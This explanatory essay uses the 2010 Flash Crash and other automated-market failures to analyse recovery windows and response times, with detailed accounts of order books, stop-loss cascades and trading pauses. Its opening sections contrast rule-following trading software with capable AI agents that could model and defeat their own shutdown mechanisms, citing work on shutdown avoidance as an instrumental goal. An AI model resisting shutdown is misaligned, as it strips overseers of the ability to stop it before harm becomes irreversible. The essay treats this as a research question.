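# Knight Capital and flash crashes as evidence on recovery windows in automated markets

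## How automated markets work and what a recovery window is

A flash crash is a very fast, large fall in a market price that is out of proportion to any news and mostly reverses soon afterwards. Flash crashes are one kind of failure in automated markets, where computers at banks, brokers and trading firms send orders to an exchange, whose computers match buyers with sellers. Three such failures are well documented: the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 in US futures and shares, the broker Knight Capital's loss from a system error on 1 August 2012, and the sterling flash crash of 7 October 2016. The trading software in such events followed rules that people had written and had no aims of its own. Its owners could switch it off, but they may not have had time to do so.

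Much writing about AI safety concerns systems that work against their own shutdown, which is a harder case than failures in automated markets. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) contrasts a train, which resists stopping only through its momentum, with a capable AI agent, which can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. Perez also notes that a stop command that arrives seconds late may come after the harm. Market failures make it possible to study this timing problem without the problem of resistance.

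### Orders, traders and linked markets

An exchange keeps an order book for each product it trades. The book lists waiting orders to buy and sell, with their prices. A limit order is an instruction to buy or sell a given quantity at a given price or better. If nobody will yet trade at that price, the order waits in the book. A market order has no price limit and trades at once against the best-priced waiting order, then the next best, until it is complete. Most exchanges rank waiting orders by price and then by time of arrival.

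Suppose a share last traded at $10.00, and buyers have left the orders in the first two columns below.

| Buyers' price | Shares wanted | Taken by a market order to sell 1,200 | Then taken by a stop-loss sale of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.99 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| $9.97 | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| $9.90 | 500 | 200 | 300 |
| $9.60 | 1,000 | 0 | 400 |

The market order to sell 1,200 shares uses up the first three lines and part of the fourth. The last trade is now at $9.90, down 1%, although nobody has learned anything new about the company.

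In the same example, an investor owns 700 shares and has placed a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, here $9.92. The trade at $9.90 triggers the order, which becomes a market order. It fills the remaining demand for 300 shares at $9.90, and the next buyer is at $9.60. This second sale is little more than half the size of the first but moves the price three times as far, because few buyers are left near the old price. The market has run short of liquidity, the quantity that people can buy or sell quickly without moving the price much. If the $9.60 trade triggers more stop-loss orders, those sales can push the price down further and trigger still more. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described this kind of chain reaction in *Preliminary Findings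 Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

Much of the liquidity in an order book comes from professionals such as market makers, who offer both to buy and to sell and earn the difference between the two prices. Some exchanges require registered market makers to keep both offers open all day, but the CFTC and SEC staffs explained that in 2010 the rules generally did not set the prices. A market maker who wanted no more shares could therefore post a "stub quote", such as an offer to buy at one cent. Nobody expected these quotes to trade, but a large enough market order could still reach them.

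High-frequency traders do similar work faster. Their software trades very often, holds positions briefly and ends the day with little inventory. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted the accounts trading one US futures contract by these habits. In the three days before the 2010 crash, about 15 high-frequency accounts made up 34% of the trading volume, and 189 slower market makers made up another 10%. Nobody in that market had a duty to keep quoting. Both groups keep their inventories small because holding a falling asset is risky, so a big enough seller can sell more than they are willing to buy. The price then has to drop until other buyers come in. Kirilenko and colleagues cite theoretical work by Huang and Wang in which this mechanism produces a crash without any bad news.

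The contract was the E-mini S&P 500, an index future. Its value follows the S&P 500 share index at $50 per index point, and investors use it to bet on the whole market or to protect a portfolio against a fall. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) can follow the same index, but it trades like a single share. The future, the fund and the underlying shares should therefore move together, and arbitrage keeps their prices in line. If the future drops 1% below the fund, a trader can buy the future, sell the fund and profit from the difference. That trade supports the future's price and pushes the fund's price down. In calm conditions it corrects small pricing errors, but when someone is selling futures on a huge scale, it spreads the selling to the share market, even if the original seller never placed an order there.

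Large investors usually give a big order to an execution program, which splits this "parent" order into many small "child" orders and sends them to the market over minutes or hours.

### The recovery window and the response time

The recovery window, W, is the time between the start of a failure and the point at which a stated harm can no longer be undone. The response time, R, is what people or automatic controls need in order to deal with it:

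R = detection + diagnosis + decision + action

Operators can correct a failure in time when their response time (R) is shorter than the recovery window (W). The stages that make up R can differ greatly in length. Operators may see within seconds that something is wrong (detection) but need an hour to find out which program is responsible (diagnosis). Shutting it off may take almost no time once someone with the authority has decided to do so.

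Chemical engineers make the same comparison when they design alarms. Their "process safety time" is the time between a failure and the hazardous event that follows if the safety system does nothing. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, divide the operator's task into detecting, understanding, deciding and acting, and require the total to fit inside the process safety time. The industry guideline they cite recommends allowing operators at least 20 to 30 minutes. They estimated that far less time was available in each of three failures of a xylene plant, so an alarm with a human response could not count as protection. Bridges (2017), in *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations*, accepts shorter times: more than 5 minutes if the operator can fix the problem from the control room and more than 10 if somebody has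 to walk out into the plant, with the whole response taking no more than half the process safety time. Those figures are for trained people who have rehearsed the response to a particular alarm. In 2009, some stock exchanges answered an incoming order in about 0.3 milliseconds on average, fast enough to answer roughly a million orders one after another in five minutes.

Akintoye and Harrow also estimate the time available by dividing the distance between the alarm level and the dangerous level by the rate of change. A trading firm could use the same method to calculate that, if it can bear a loss of $200 million and is losing $8 million a minute, it has 25 minutes. The engineers' formula measures time from the alarm, whereas W starts at the failure itself, so a fault that runs unnoticed for ten minutes has already used up ten minutes of W. The formula also assumes a steady rate. In the order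 book above, each further share sold did more damage than the last, so an estimate based on the first minutes of such a fall would be too long.

W also depends on whose harm we consider. For a firm whose software is misfiring, the window closes when its losses exceed what its capital and lenders can cover. Knight Capital lost around $440 million and came "perilously close to extinction", according to WatersTechnology's *Risk Management a Challenge When Algos Go Rogue*.

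The recovery window can close far sooner for a customer. The investor with the stop-loss order received $6,810 for 700 shares that had been worth $7,000 a moment earlier. If new buyers bring the share back to $10.00 within a minute, there has been a price recovery, the return of a market price towards its earlier level. But the investor no longer owns the shares and is still $190 short, and the people who bought at $9.90 and $9.60 have the $190. Loss recovery, the return of money to those who lost it, needs a further step, such as an exchange cancelling the trades. Without that step, the investor's window closed when the order executed, a fraction of a second after the trigger. Perez writes that when software agents trade, unwinding a completed trade is generally slow, costly and incomplete.

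The market as a whole may have the longest window of the three. Buyers can correct a distorted price for as long as they are willing to come back, but a rebound the same afternoon may not be enough to repair the failure of a large firm or a lasting loss of confidence. People can correct the same event in time for the market but too late for a customer, so a claim that they "stopped it in time" is incomplete unless it specifies the harm.

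### Software without persistent goals

Software without persistent goals follows fixed rules and does not plan towards an outcome, adapt to obstacles or resist being switched off, though it may still run for years. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes agentic systems as persistent, autonomous, goal-directed and operating in open environments, and acknowledges that ordinary software has long had some of these properties. Services run for long periods, and background programs act without prompting. A trading program does both, in a market where it deals with strangers. But it does not generate its own courses of action as it runs, which is central to the paper's definition of agency.

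The execution program behind the large sale on 6 May 2010 was set to sell 75,000 contracts at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. In everyday speech that is a goal, and it persists until the last contract is sold, but in the program the target is only a number. The program measures recent volume, sends the next order, subtracts what it has sold and stops at zero. If an operator changes the number, the program sells the new amount, and if an operator kills the process, no rule in the program makes it try to continue.

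*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reproduces a five-step scale by Chiappetta and Mahari that runs from purely reactive behaviour, with no representation of a goal, to a robust policy that persists across contexts. An execution program sits near the bottom. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that staying in operation helps with almost any goal, so a system that plans well enough towards a goal may come to avoid shutdown as a means to it. This argument does not apply to a program that does no planning.

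The boundary between following fixed rules and pursuing a goal is not always clear. Brokers use routing software that sends an order to a second exchange when the first is slow to respond, which looks much like getting round an obstacle. The software still counts as following fixed rules because a programmer wrote that detour in advance, but halting trade at one exchange may leave the selling to continue at another. There is also a philosophical objection. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, either from a system's behaviour or from its internal states. This is a serious difficulty for a neural network but a smaller one for a conventional trading program, whose owner can read the rules and see what happens after a stop.

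### Tight coupling and interactive complexity

Software that is easy to switch off can still fail in ways that are hard to understand. The standard explanation comes from the sociologist Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow's theory is based on two properties of systems.

Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly and directly that there is little slack for correction. *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, lists the signs: delays are impossible, the order of steps is fixed, there is only one way to reach the result, and the only buffers are those the designers put in. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another outside the normal sequence of production, through shared components, feedback loops and controls that interfere with each other.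 Operators often have only indirect information about these interactions. A system can have one property without the other. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and when it fails everyone can see what has happened. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

Where interactive complexity and tight coupling are both high, Perrow expects small failures to combine in ways that no designer foresaw, confuse the operators and spread before anyone understands them. At Three Mile Island, four failures coincided, each easy to handle alone. The instruments gave correct but misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse by following their training. A newcomer to the control room worked out the problem about two hours in. Perrow also argued that tight coupling requires fast decisions from the centre, where people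 can see the whole system, while complexity requires decisions by people close enough to the machinery to notice something odd, and that an organisation can hardly arrange for both. In the terms used above, tight coupling shortens W, and interactive complexity lengthens R, mostly by slowing diagnosis.

Markets seem to fit this description. *Accidents, Normal* suggests global financial markets as a recent addition to the list of risky systems. *Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) drew on 189 interviews with market participants and fieldwork at a trading firm, and concluded that automated markets have both properties. *Large-scale Complex IT Systems* (2011) attributes the 2010 crash to interactions among separately managed programs, none of which had a software bug. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), automation can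 tighten the coupling further by removing the time, visibility and opportunity that people need to intervene.

Perrow's theory is about accidents that cannot be prevented, which are rare. Perrow called these "system accidents" and attributed them to unforeseen interactions. Far more often, an accident happens because one component fails, and somebody could have prevented the accident. Perrow did not count Bhopal or Chernobyl as system accidents. Proponents of high reliability theory, a rival school, put more faith in training and in learning from experience, and Min and Borch think trading firms could reduce some of their risk by borrowing from it.

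Coupling can also change. Air traffic control became less tightly coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible. The nearest equivalent on an exchange is the trading pause, a short halt that starts automatically. On the exchange that lists the E-mini, a pause begins when a run of stop-loss orders would carry the price beyond a preset range, and it lasts between 5 and 20 seconds depending on the contract. Traders can enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades take place. Five seconds is too short to diagnose a software fault, but it is long enough for new buy orders to reach the book.

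## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: the futures market

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the E-mini S&P 500 future lost nearly 5% of its value in three and a half minutes and recovered within about ten. Share prices had been weak all day, and investors were worried about the Greek government's debt, which had led to violence in Athens the day before. But no news from that afternoon explains the sudden drop. Investors traded 5.7 million E-mini contracts that day, more than twice the average of the previous three days. The times below are Eastern. CME Group, which owns the exchange, gives them in Central time, an hour earlier. Kirilenko and colleagues mistakenly add "CT" to the starting time of 2:32 p.m. when they quote the official report.

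### The fall and the rebound

At 2:32 a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its large share portfolio against a further fall. *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) names the company as Waddell & Reed. According to the official account of the crash, the final report of the CFTC and SEC staffs (30 September 2010), this was the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position since the start of the year.

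The price drifted down for about ten minutes, as it had for much of the day, then began to fall steeply at around 2:42. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the quantity at the start of the day.

CME's chief executive later described the last second to regulators in *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (Donohue, 2010). The E-mini was trading just under 1,070 points at 2:45:27 when several sellers pushed it down to 1,062. That price triggered a stop-loss order for 150 contracts, which moved the price to 1,060.25 and triggered further stops that took it to 1,059. Another 150-contract stop then took it to 1,056. In all, the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points took 5 milliseconds and about 400 contracts. Roughly 500 contracts were usually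 waiting at the best price alone that week, so a sale of 400 might not ordinarily have moved the price at all.

The trade at 1,056 would have set off more stops, but at 2:45:28 CME's automatic trading pause, called Stop Logic, halted order matching. The E-mini's preset range for triggering the pause was 6 points, or about half a percent. The pause lasted five seconds, and an auction then set a new opening price, as it does at the start of each trading day. Trading resumed at 2:45:33 at 1,056.75, and within three minutes the price reached 1,097.

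The sell program sold its remaining 40,000 contracts by about 2:51, while the price was climbing. It averaged more than 6,000 contracts a minute, compared with about 2,700 during the fall. That rate is more than 9% of the volume CME recorded for those minutes, so some of the published times or quantities are probably rough. Aldrich and colleagues date the full recovery to 2:55. According to the official report, the E-mini was back near its earlier level by 3:08.

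The rebound came too late for traders whose stops had already executed. CME cancelled no E-mini trades, although the stock exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades in single shares. A trader whose 150-contract stop executed at between 1,059 and 1,056 sold roughly 40 points below the price three minutes later. The trader's recovery window closed within milliseconds, and at $50 a point the loss was about $300,000.

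### Why the program sold faster as the market fell

The program's 9% rule makes some sense, since a busy market can usually absorb more sales than a quiet one. The rule goes wrong when volume rises for reasons other than an increase in willing buyers. The first two columns below come from CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), and the other two are calculated by dividing each five-minute figure by five and taking 9% of the result.

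| Period (Eastern time) | Contracts traded | Average per minute | 9% of that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 | 14,776 | 1,330 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 | 32,345 | 2,911 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 | 49,531 | 4,458 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 | 55,219 | 4,970 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 | 41,038 | 3,693 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 112,800 | 22,560 | 2,030 |

Volume more than tripled between the first period and the third, from about 14,800 contracts a minute to 49,500, and the program's target rose in proportion, from about 1,330 to 4,460. At about 1,330 contracts a minute, the program would have needed 56 minutes to sell everything, and by 2:45 it would have sold about 17,000 contracts, half of what it did sell. Applying the 9% rule to each minute's volume, with a one-minute delay, gives 36,000 to 38,000 contracts by 2:45, which is fairly close to the actual figure.

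Part of the extra volume came from the program's own sales. Suppose a high-frequency trader buys ten contracts from the program but doesn't want to hold them, so it sells them to a second high-frequency trader, who sells them to a third. Volume is now thirty contracts, but the only new supply was the original ten, and nobody has yet agreed to keep them. The program counts all thirty and sells more in the next minute.

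This "hot potato" effect, as the official report called it, was strongest just before the pause. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, about 49% of all volume, and bought only about 200 more than they sold. Total volume in those 14 seconds must have been around 55,000 contracts, as much as in an average minute of the busiest period in the table.

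A simple model gives an idea of how strong the feedback could become. Let V be the volume in a minute and B the part of it that has nothing to do with the program. Let m be the average number of times that a contract from the program changes hands, counting the program's own sale, before it reaches somebody who keeps it. If all of this happens within a minute, then

V (this minute) = B + 0.09 × m × V (previous minute)

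If m is below about 11, volume settles at B / (1 − 0.09m). If every buyer keeps what they buy (m = 1), the program raises total volume by about a tenth. If each contract changes hands six times (m = 6), the program more than doubles it. If m is above about 11, volume does not settle, and the program sells faster every minute until it has nothing left to sell. The published figures are not enough to calculate m, and B must have risen as other people began to sell, so the model cannot be used to calculate how much of the day's volume the program caused.

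Albert Kyle, one of the economists behind the Kirilenko study, describes the same loop in the slides *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He argues that the hot-potato volume made the program sell faster and probably increased its temporary effect on the price. The program carried out its instructions correctly, and including a minimum price in them would have been enough to break the loop.

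### What the trading records show

The most detailed evidence about who did what comes from Kirilenko and colleagues, who had access to confidential CME records of E-mini trades from 3 to 6 May. The records identify the account on each side of every trade and cover more than 15,000 accounts.

An account counts as an intermediary in the study if, over the three days before the crash (3 to 5 May), it traded at least 10 contracts on one day, its net position at the close averaged no more than 5% of its volume, and its position stayed close to that closing level from minute to minute. The 16 most active intermediaries are classed as high-frequency traders and the others as market makers. Since these classes are based only on those three days, an account that behaved differently during the crash stays in its class. "Fundamental" buyers and sellers are accounts that ended a day with a net position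 of at least 15% of their volume, as a pension fund or mutual fund might. The remaining accounts, except very small ones, are "opportunistic" traders, including arbitrageurs who trade the future against shares.

The intermediaries had little capacity to absorb a sale of this size. The high-frequency traders together held no more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers no more than 1,500. Their combined inventories stayed below 6,000, less than a tenth of what the program had to sell.

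During the fall, fundamental sellers sold 33,944 more contracts than fundamental buyers bought. Opportunistic traders bought most of the excess, probably because they could sell shares at the same time and so carried less risk. The excess is almost equal to the program's sales up to 2:45, so without the program the other fundamental sellers and buyers would have roughly balanced, if they had still traded as they did. That is a large assumption, since some of them may have sold because the price was falling.

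Kirilenko and colleagues also tested whether the intermediaries changed their behaviour. For each second, they related the change in a group's inventory to the price change in that second and in each of the 20 seconds before it. They checked whether the relationship seen on ordinary days still held between 2:32 and the pause. It held almost exactly for the high-frequency traders but not for the market makers. During the rebound, some of the individual estimates for the high-frequency traders moved, but a joint test showed little sign of a change.

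Despite this result, high-frequency traders may still have deepened the fall. They often take the last waiting orders at a price just before the price moves. From 3 to 5 May, they made 34% of all sales to waiting buyers, but 55% of the last 100 contracts sold this way before a fall in price. In a deep market this hardly matters, because new orders soon replace the old ones. Shortly before the pause on 6 May, they quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had bought earlier in the fall, and the price dropped sharply further. Their software was following the same rules as earlier in the week, and 2,000 contracts was a normal quantity for them, but it was nearly twice what buyers were still offering to take at 2:45:28. The market makers kept their contracts until after the pause.

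The records also include only completed trades, not cancelled orders, and a firm stops offering to buy by cancelling its orders. The finding of "no change" therefore applies to how high-frequency traders traded, but they may have offered less liquidity than before.

### The dispute over causes

In the official account, the crash happened because the sell program hit a market where traders were already nervous and buyers were scarce. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement issued the day after the report's release, CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton stressed that "there was no one culprit". Most of the argument since then has been about how much the program contributed to the crash.

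In its reply to the report, CME Group (2010) argued that the sale deserved little blame because it was a legitimate hedge and made up only 1.3% of the day's volume. The seller accounted for less than 5% of sales in the three and a half minutes of the steepest fall, and it sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising.

The first two of these figures are weaker evidence than they look. Volume counts a contract each time it changed hands in the hot-potato trading, while the program only sold. A better comparison is with the 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were willing to hold, and the sale was far larger than that. The program's share was low in the last minutes partly because it followed the previous minute's volume, so it fell behind when volume shot up. CME also had a stake, as the owner of the market where the crash seems to have started. Within four days of the crash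 it suggested that the stock exchanges' inconsistent rules were to blame, and CME Group (2015) repeated that the futures market was not the cause.

CME's point about the rebound is harder to answer, because the program sold faster after 2:45:33 than before, and the price still rose. Heavy selling alone therefore cannot have been enough to bring the market down. It did so only while buyers were scarce, so an explanation of the crash has to account for that scarcity.

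Some economists doubt that the size of the selling is a puzzle. In *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, Kyle and Anna Obizhaeva compare 2010 with four other episodes, including the crashes of 1929 and 1987 and the French bank Société Générale's liquidation of a rogue trader's positions in 2008. They find the excess selling exceptional when measured against each market's normal pace of business, though it can seem too small to have caused the damage when measured in days and hours.

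Arbitrage normally lets a seller of futures reach buyers of the S&P 500 fund and of the shares as well. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen argue that this connection may have broken. The seller would then have had only the E-mini's own buyers to rely on, at great cost to itself. Menkveld and Yueshen used data from Waddell & Reed and snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article about the study, stock prices on different exchanges had diverged just before the crash, and the first stocks to show this were the first to crash.

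The order of events fits the theory, but Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". Stress in the market could have produced the same pattern by causing arbitrage to fail. The connection also cannot have been broken for the whole fall, because the opportunistic traders in the Kirilenko study were absorbing most of the selling, apparently through arbitrage. A break in the last minute or two would be consistent with both studies.

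Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell directly to waiting buyers. Nanex, a company that sells market data, had argued that the program never sold this way and only posted offers for others to accept, which would have pushed prices down much less.

Another explanation involves the toxicity of order flow, which is what David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara (2011) call the risk to a market maker of trading with people who know more. Their measure of toxicity rises when trading becomes lopsided towards buying or selling, and they found it at abnormal levels in the hours before the crash. Market makers who keep losing to better-informed customers have good reason to withdraw, which would explain why so few buyers were left by mid-afternoon. This mostly adds to the official account, because somebody still had to sell into the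 thin market.

#### The case against Navinder Sarao

In April 2015, the CFTC and the US Department of Justice accused Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", which means placing large orders with no intention of trading. According to the authorities, Sarao repeatedly filled the E-mini order book with offers to sell at prices somewhat above the market, which led other traders to see what looked like heavy supply and lower their own prices. They said he moved or cancelled the offers to avoid trading. Experts for the government argued that imbalances between buy and sell orders, even far from the current price, significantly affect later prices. CME's review in 2010 had found no sign of illegal trading.

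Aldrich and colleagues tested the argument with the complete record of the visible order book, ten price levels deep on each side and accurate to the millisecond. They found that sell orders accumulated in the hour before the crash at the distant price levels where spoofing would put them. But across a range of days, imbalances at those levels had almost no relationship with how prices moved next. They concluded that the crash would probably have happened without Sarao, and that even if it would not have, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. In their view, the state of the market and the way Waddell & Reed sold were enough to explain the crash.

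Sarao's role in the crash cannot be ruled out entirely. Some firms' software may have monitored the deeper levels of the book and stopped buying because of the orders there, and nobody outside the firms can inspect those programs. Sarao's 2016 guilty plea to spoofing and wire fraud establishes the conduct but not its effect on 6 May. If the prosecutors' theory of the crash were right, it would be rather alarming, because it would mean that one fairly small trader could help bring down the largest share-index market in the world.

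Heavy message traffic on the exchange is a less likely cause. Aldrich and colleagues compared 6 May with 9 August 2011, when CME handled more messages than on any earlier day. That afternoon was also tense, and prices followed a similar path apart from the plunge and rebound. The market did not crash, even though the flow of messages peaked higher than it had on 6 May.

### Did the five-second pause turn the market?

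The pause certainly interrupted the run of stop-loss orders. Donohue's account leaves little doubt that the sale at 1,056 would have triggered more stop-loss orders, with very few buyers left below that price. It is much less certain that the pause also caused the rebound.

The timing is the best evidence that the pause stopped the fall. The E-mini had dropped 12.75 points in the half second before the pause. It reopened slightly higher five seconds later and gained 40 points in three minutes, although the largest seller was still selling. The mechanism is also plausible. Without a pause, each new buying order met a stop-loss sale within milliseconds. During the pause, buying orders could accumulate, and the auction then matched them with the waiting sales at a single price. The S&P 500 fund had no such safeguard, but it turned at about the same moment, as one would expect if its price was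 following the E-mini's.

CME became more confident over time that its safeguard, which paused trading, had helped the market recover. On 10 May 2010, it wrote that the safeguard had "arguably" worked very well. In June, Donohue believed that it had "positively influenced" the recovery. By October, CME Group credited the pause with letting in the orders that led to the rally and restored order in the stock market. None of these documents contains a test of whether the market would have rebounded without the pause.

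Such a test would need a set of similar plunges, some with a pause and some without, and there was only one on 6 May. The pause starts only after a violent fall, so if violent falls tend to reverse, prices will usually rise after the pause even if it has no effect. The match between the pause and the lowest price is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any rebound that begins at the reopening makes the last price before the pause the low.

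Donohue compared the E-mini with individual shares. Procter & Gamble and Accenture, whose exchanges had nothing like Stop Logic, kept falling for a minute or two after the E-mini began to recover. But shares differ from the E-mini in too many other ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of Stop Logic. Each share traded on several exchanges with different rules, and the New York Stock Exchange had its own safeguard, which slowed trading in a falling share while other exchanges carried on.

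Aldrich and colleagues proposed a rival explanation for the recovery, based on delays in the data feeds. From about the start of the crash, reports of trades in the S&P 500 fund reached the public record later and later, so traders were looking at old prices without knowing it. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the rules required the reports to be labeled as late. The labels appeared shortly after the pause, and the recovery began at once. A trading firm that cannot trust its prices has reason to stop buying, and to return when it knows which prices are old. Aldrich and colleagues called this explanation preliminary. The delays might only have been a side effect of frantic trading. The pause may also have been necessary for the labels to catch up, in which case the recovery needed the pause, but the pause alone would not have produced it.

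Computer simulations can provide comparisons that the historical record does not, but they are less realistic. Lee, Cheng and Koh, in *Would Price Limits Have Made Any Difference to the “Flash Crash”*, built an artificial market with an index and three shares, each share trading on two exchanges. The traders were small programs. Some placed random orders, some followed trends, some did arbitrage, and others supplied the initial selling and the stop-loss orders. Each run lasted 900 seconds, and the exchanges slowed down one after the other, as stock exchanges had done on 6 May.

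In these runs, prices collapsed when the first exchange slowed down and became unstable again as trading returned to normal speed. The instability lasted longer when the two slowdowns were closer together. Limits on how much each trader could hold made the swings more violent. Replacing continuous trading with periodic auctions, which removes the advantage of speed, made no obvious difference. Lee and colleagues also tried price limits that took effect after falls of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% from a recent price. They reported smaller maximum losses and fewer extreme movements, with the best results at 20% to 30%. They thought that a 40% limit took effect too late and that a 10% limit interfered unnecessarily.

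Their figures are less consistent than this summary. For one of the three shares, the largest fall was 98% in the basic scenario, 30% with the 30% limit and 48% with the 20% limit. For another, the corresponding falls were 2%, 39% and 19%. These differences suggest that chance had a large effect on the results of each run.

The simulated limits were also far too wide to have affected the E-mini. Its highest and lowest prices between 2 and 3 p.m. on 6 May were less than 8% apart, so a 20% limit would never have been triggered. The market-wide trading halts of the time were not triggered either, because the Dow Jones index fell by just under 10% and at that hour only a 20% fall would have stopped trading. Stop Logic paused trading for five seconds after a move of half a percent, on the only exchange where the E-mini traded. The simulations contain no safeguard like it. They are more informative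 about what happens when several exchanges trade the same share and slow down at different times.

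## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010: individual stocks and funds

The E-mini began to climb as soon as its five-second pause ended at 2:45:33, but many shares and exchange-traded funds were still falling. The Dow Jones index of 30 large companies reached its low only at 2:47. It then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half, nearly everything it had lost in the previous five minutes, according to SEC chairman Mary Schapiro's Senate testimony (2010) in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. After 2:50, some sellers were still trading against stub quotes, the placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use.

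Most of the market had moderate losses that afternoon. In their preliminary findings, the CFTC and SEC staffs calculated that about 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 p.m. price. Their final report added that more than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were priced within that range. In the same 20 minutes, however, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices 60% or more away from the 2:40 level. These were a small fraction of the 17 million trades in listed shares between 2 and 3 p.m. Shares in the consulting company Accenture sold for about $40 at 2:45, for one cent soon afterwards and for $41 within minutes, according to Kiplinger's *Will Flash Crash Trades Stand?*

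Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) did worse than company shares. More than a quarter of all ETFs fell temporarily to less than half their 2 p.m. price, and ETFs made up about 70% of the securities that lost 60% or more. One large fund company told the SEC that 14 of its US share funds had traded at 15 cents or less, while its bond funds seemed to trade at reasonable prices. The funds' holdings had not fallen comparably. When the fund companies valued them as usual at 4 p.m., they noticed nothing out of the ordinary.

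### Why the buyers left

Most of what is known about the missing buyers comes from interviews with trading firms that the CFTC and SEC staffs conducted for their final report. Many firms that normally supply liquidity had set their systems to stop trading if prices moved beyond certain limits. The plunge at about 2:45 p.m. crossed those limits, and the systems stopped. Each firm's staff then had to decide whether it was safe to resume trading.

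They had to check whether the prices came from faulty data, whether the fall had pushed their firm's positions past its risk limits or wiped out the day's profit, and whether its computers could cope with the volume of orders. They also had to consider that the exchanges might later cancel some of the firm's trades and not others. Because so many kinds of security were falling together, some feared that a disaster they had not yet heard about had happened, and that their trading strategies could not handle it.

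Some firms resumed quoting but offered worse prices or smaller quantities, and a significant number withdrew completely. Others switched to trading by hand, but with volume up nearly tenfold, their traders could keep up with only some of the securities they usually handled.

According to the final report, six of a group of 12 high-frequency firms in the share market also cut back their trading at some point after 2:45. Two more or less stopped at about 2:47 and did not return that day. The other four cut back for between one and 21 minutes, although the longest of these periods began at 2:57, too late to explain the worst prices.

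People intervened in the Flash Crash within minutes. Software detected the problem in a fraction of a second, and the firms' staff then diagnosed it and decided what to do far faster than chemical plant operators are expected to. This kept the firms from making large bets on prices they had good reason to distrust. But their checks also took buyers out of the market when investors whose stop-loss orders had triggered needed them immediately.

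A firm's own pause also differs from the one on the E-mini, which stopped buyers and sellers together. When a firm paused its system, its offers to buy disappeared while everyone else's sell orders kept arriving. One firm can do this without much effect, but the final report concluded that a liquidity crisis can develop when many do it at once. Dealers in sterling withdrew in a similar way in 2016.

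On 10 June 2010 the SEC approved a trial of coordinated trading pauses. If a share in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange would stop trading it for five minutes. The first version left out the funds, which had been worst affected on 6 May, but the SEC added a list of them in September.

The firms' worry about cancelled trades was reasonable, because a firm that bought during the panic, when the market needed buyers, could lose money if the exchanges cancelled its purchases but not its sales. Suppose a share was at $60 before the crash. A firm buys 1,000 shares at $20 and sells them at $50 as the price recovers, apparently making $30,000. The exchanges then cancel the purchase, because $20 was plainly a mistake, but let the sale stand. The firm has now sold 1,000 shares that it doesn't own. If the price is back at $59, it must spend $59,000 to replace shares that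 it sold for $50,000, a loss of $9,000.

The committee that advised the CFTC and the SEC on the crash thought that uncertainty about the point at which exchanges would cancel trades had made the crash worse, because some automated traders withdraw from a very fast market until they are more certain. Delays in market data added to the uncertainty, although the final report did not identify them as the main cause of the crash.

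### How sell orders reached one-cent quotes

With so few buyers left, even ordinary sell orders could push prices down sharply. Many of these orders came from individual investors. Brokers often pass such orders to wholesale firms called internalizers, which buy the customer's shares themselves instead of sending the order to an exchange. On 6 May many internalizers stopped doing this and sent most or all of the orders on, so the exchanges received a large amount of retail selling that they would not normally have seen.

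Stop-loss orders added to the selling. The brokerage firm Themis Trading paraphrased Schapiro's speech that September, *Strengthening Our Equity Market Structure* (2010), as saying that these orders had "backfired" on individual investors. The firm's notes put the total triggered at $2 billion in half an hour. Many of the orders became market orders, and once the serious buyers had gone, a market order to sell could execute against a stub quote of one cent. Some buyers likewise paid stub quotes of as much as $100,000 for a single share.

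According to the preliminary findings, most sales against stub quotes were short sales, in which the seller did not yet own the shares. The share was about 70% between 2:45 and 2:50 and about 90% in the next five minutes. It seems unlikely that many speculators wanted to sell short at a cent, since the price could hardly go lower. Some of the sales may have counted as short only because an internalizer sold shares on an exchange before buying them from its customer.

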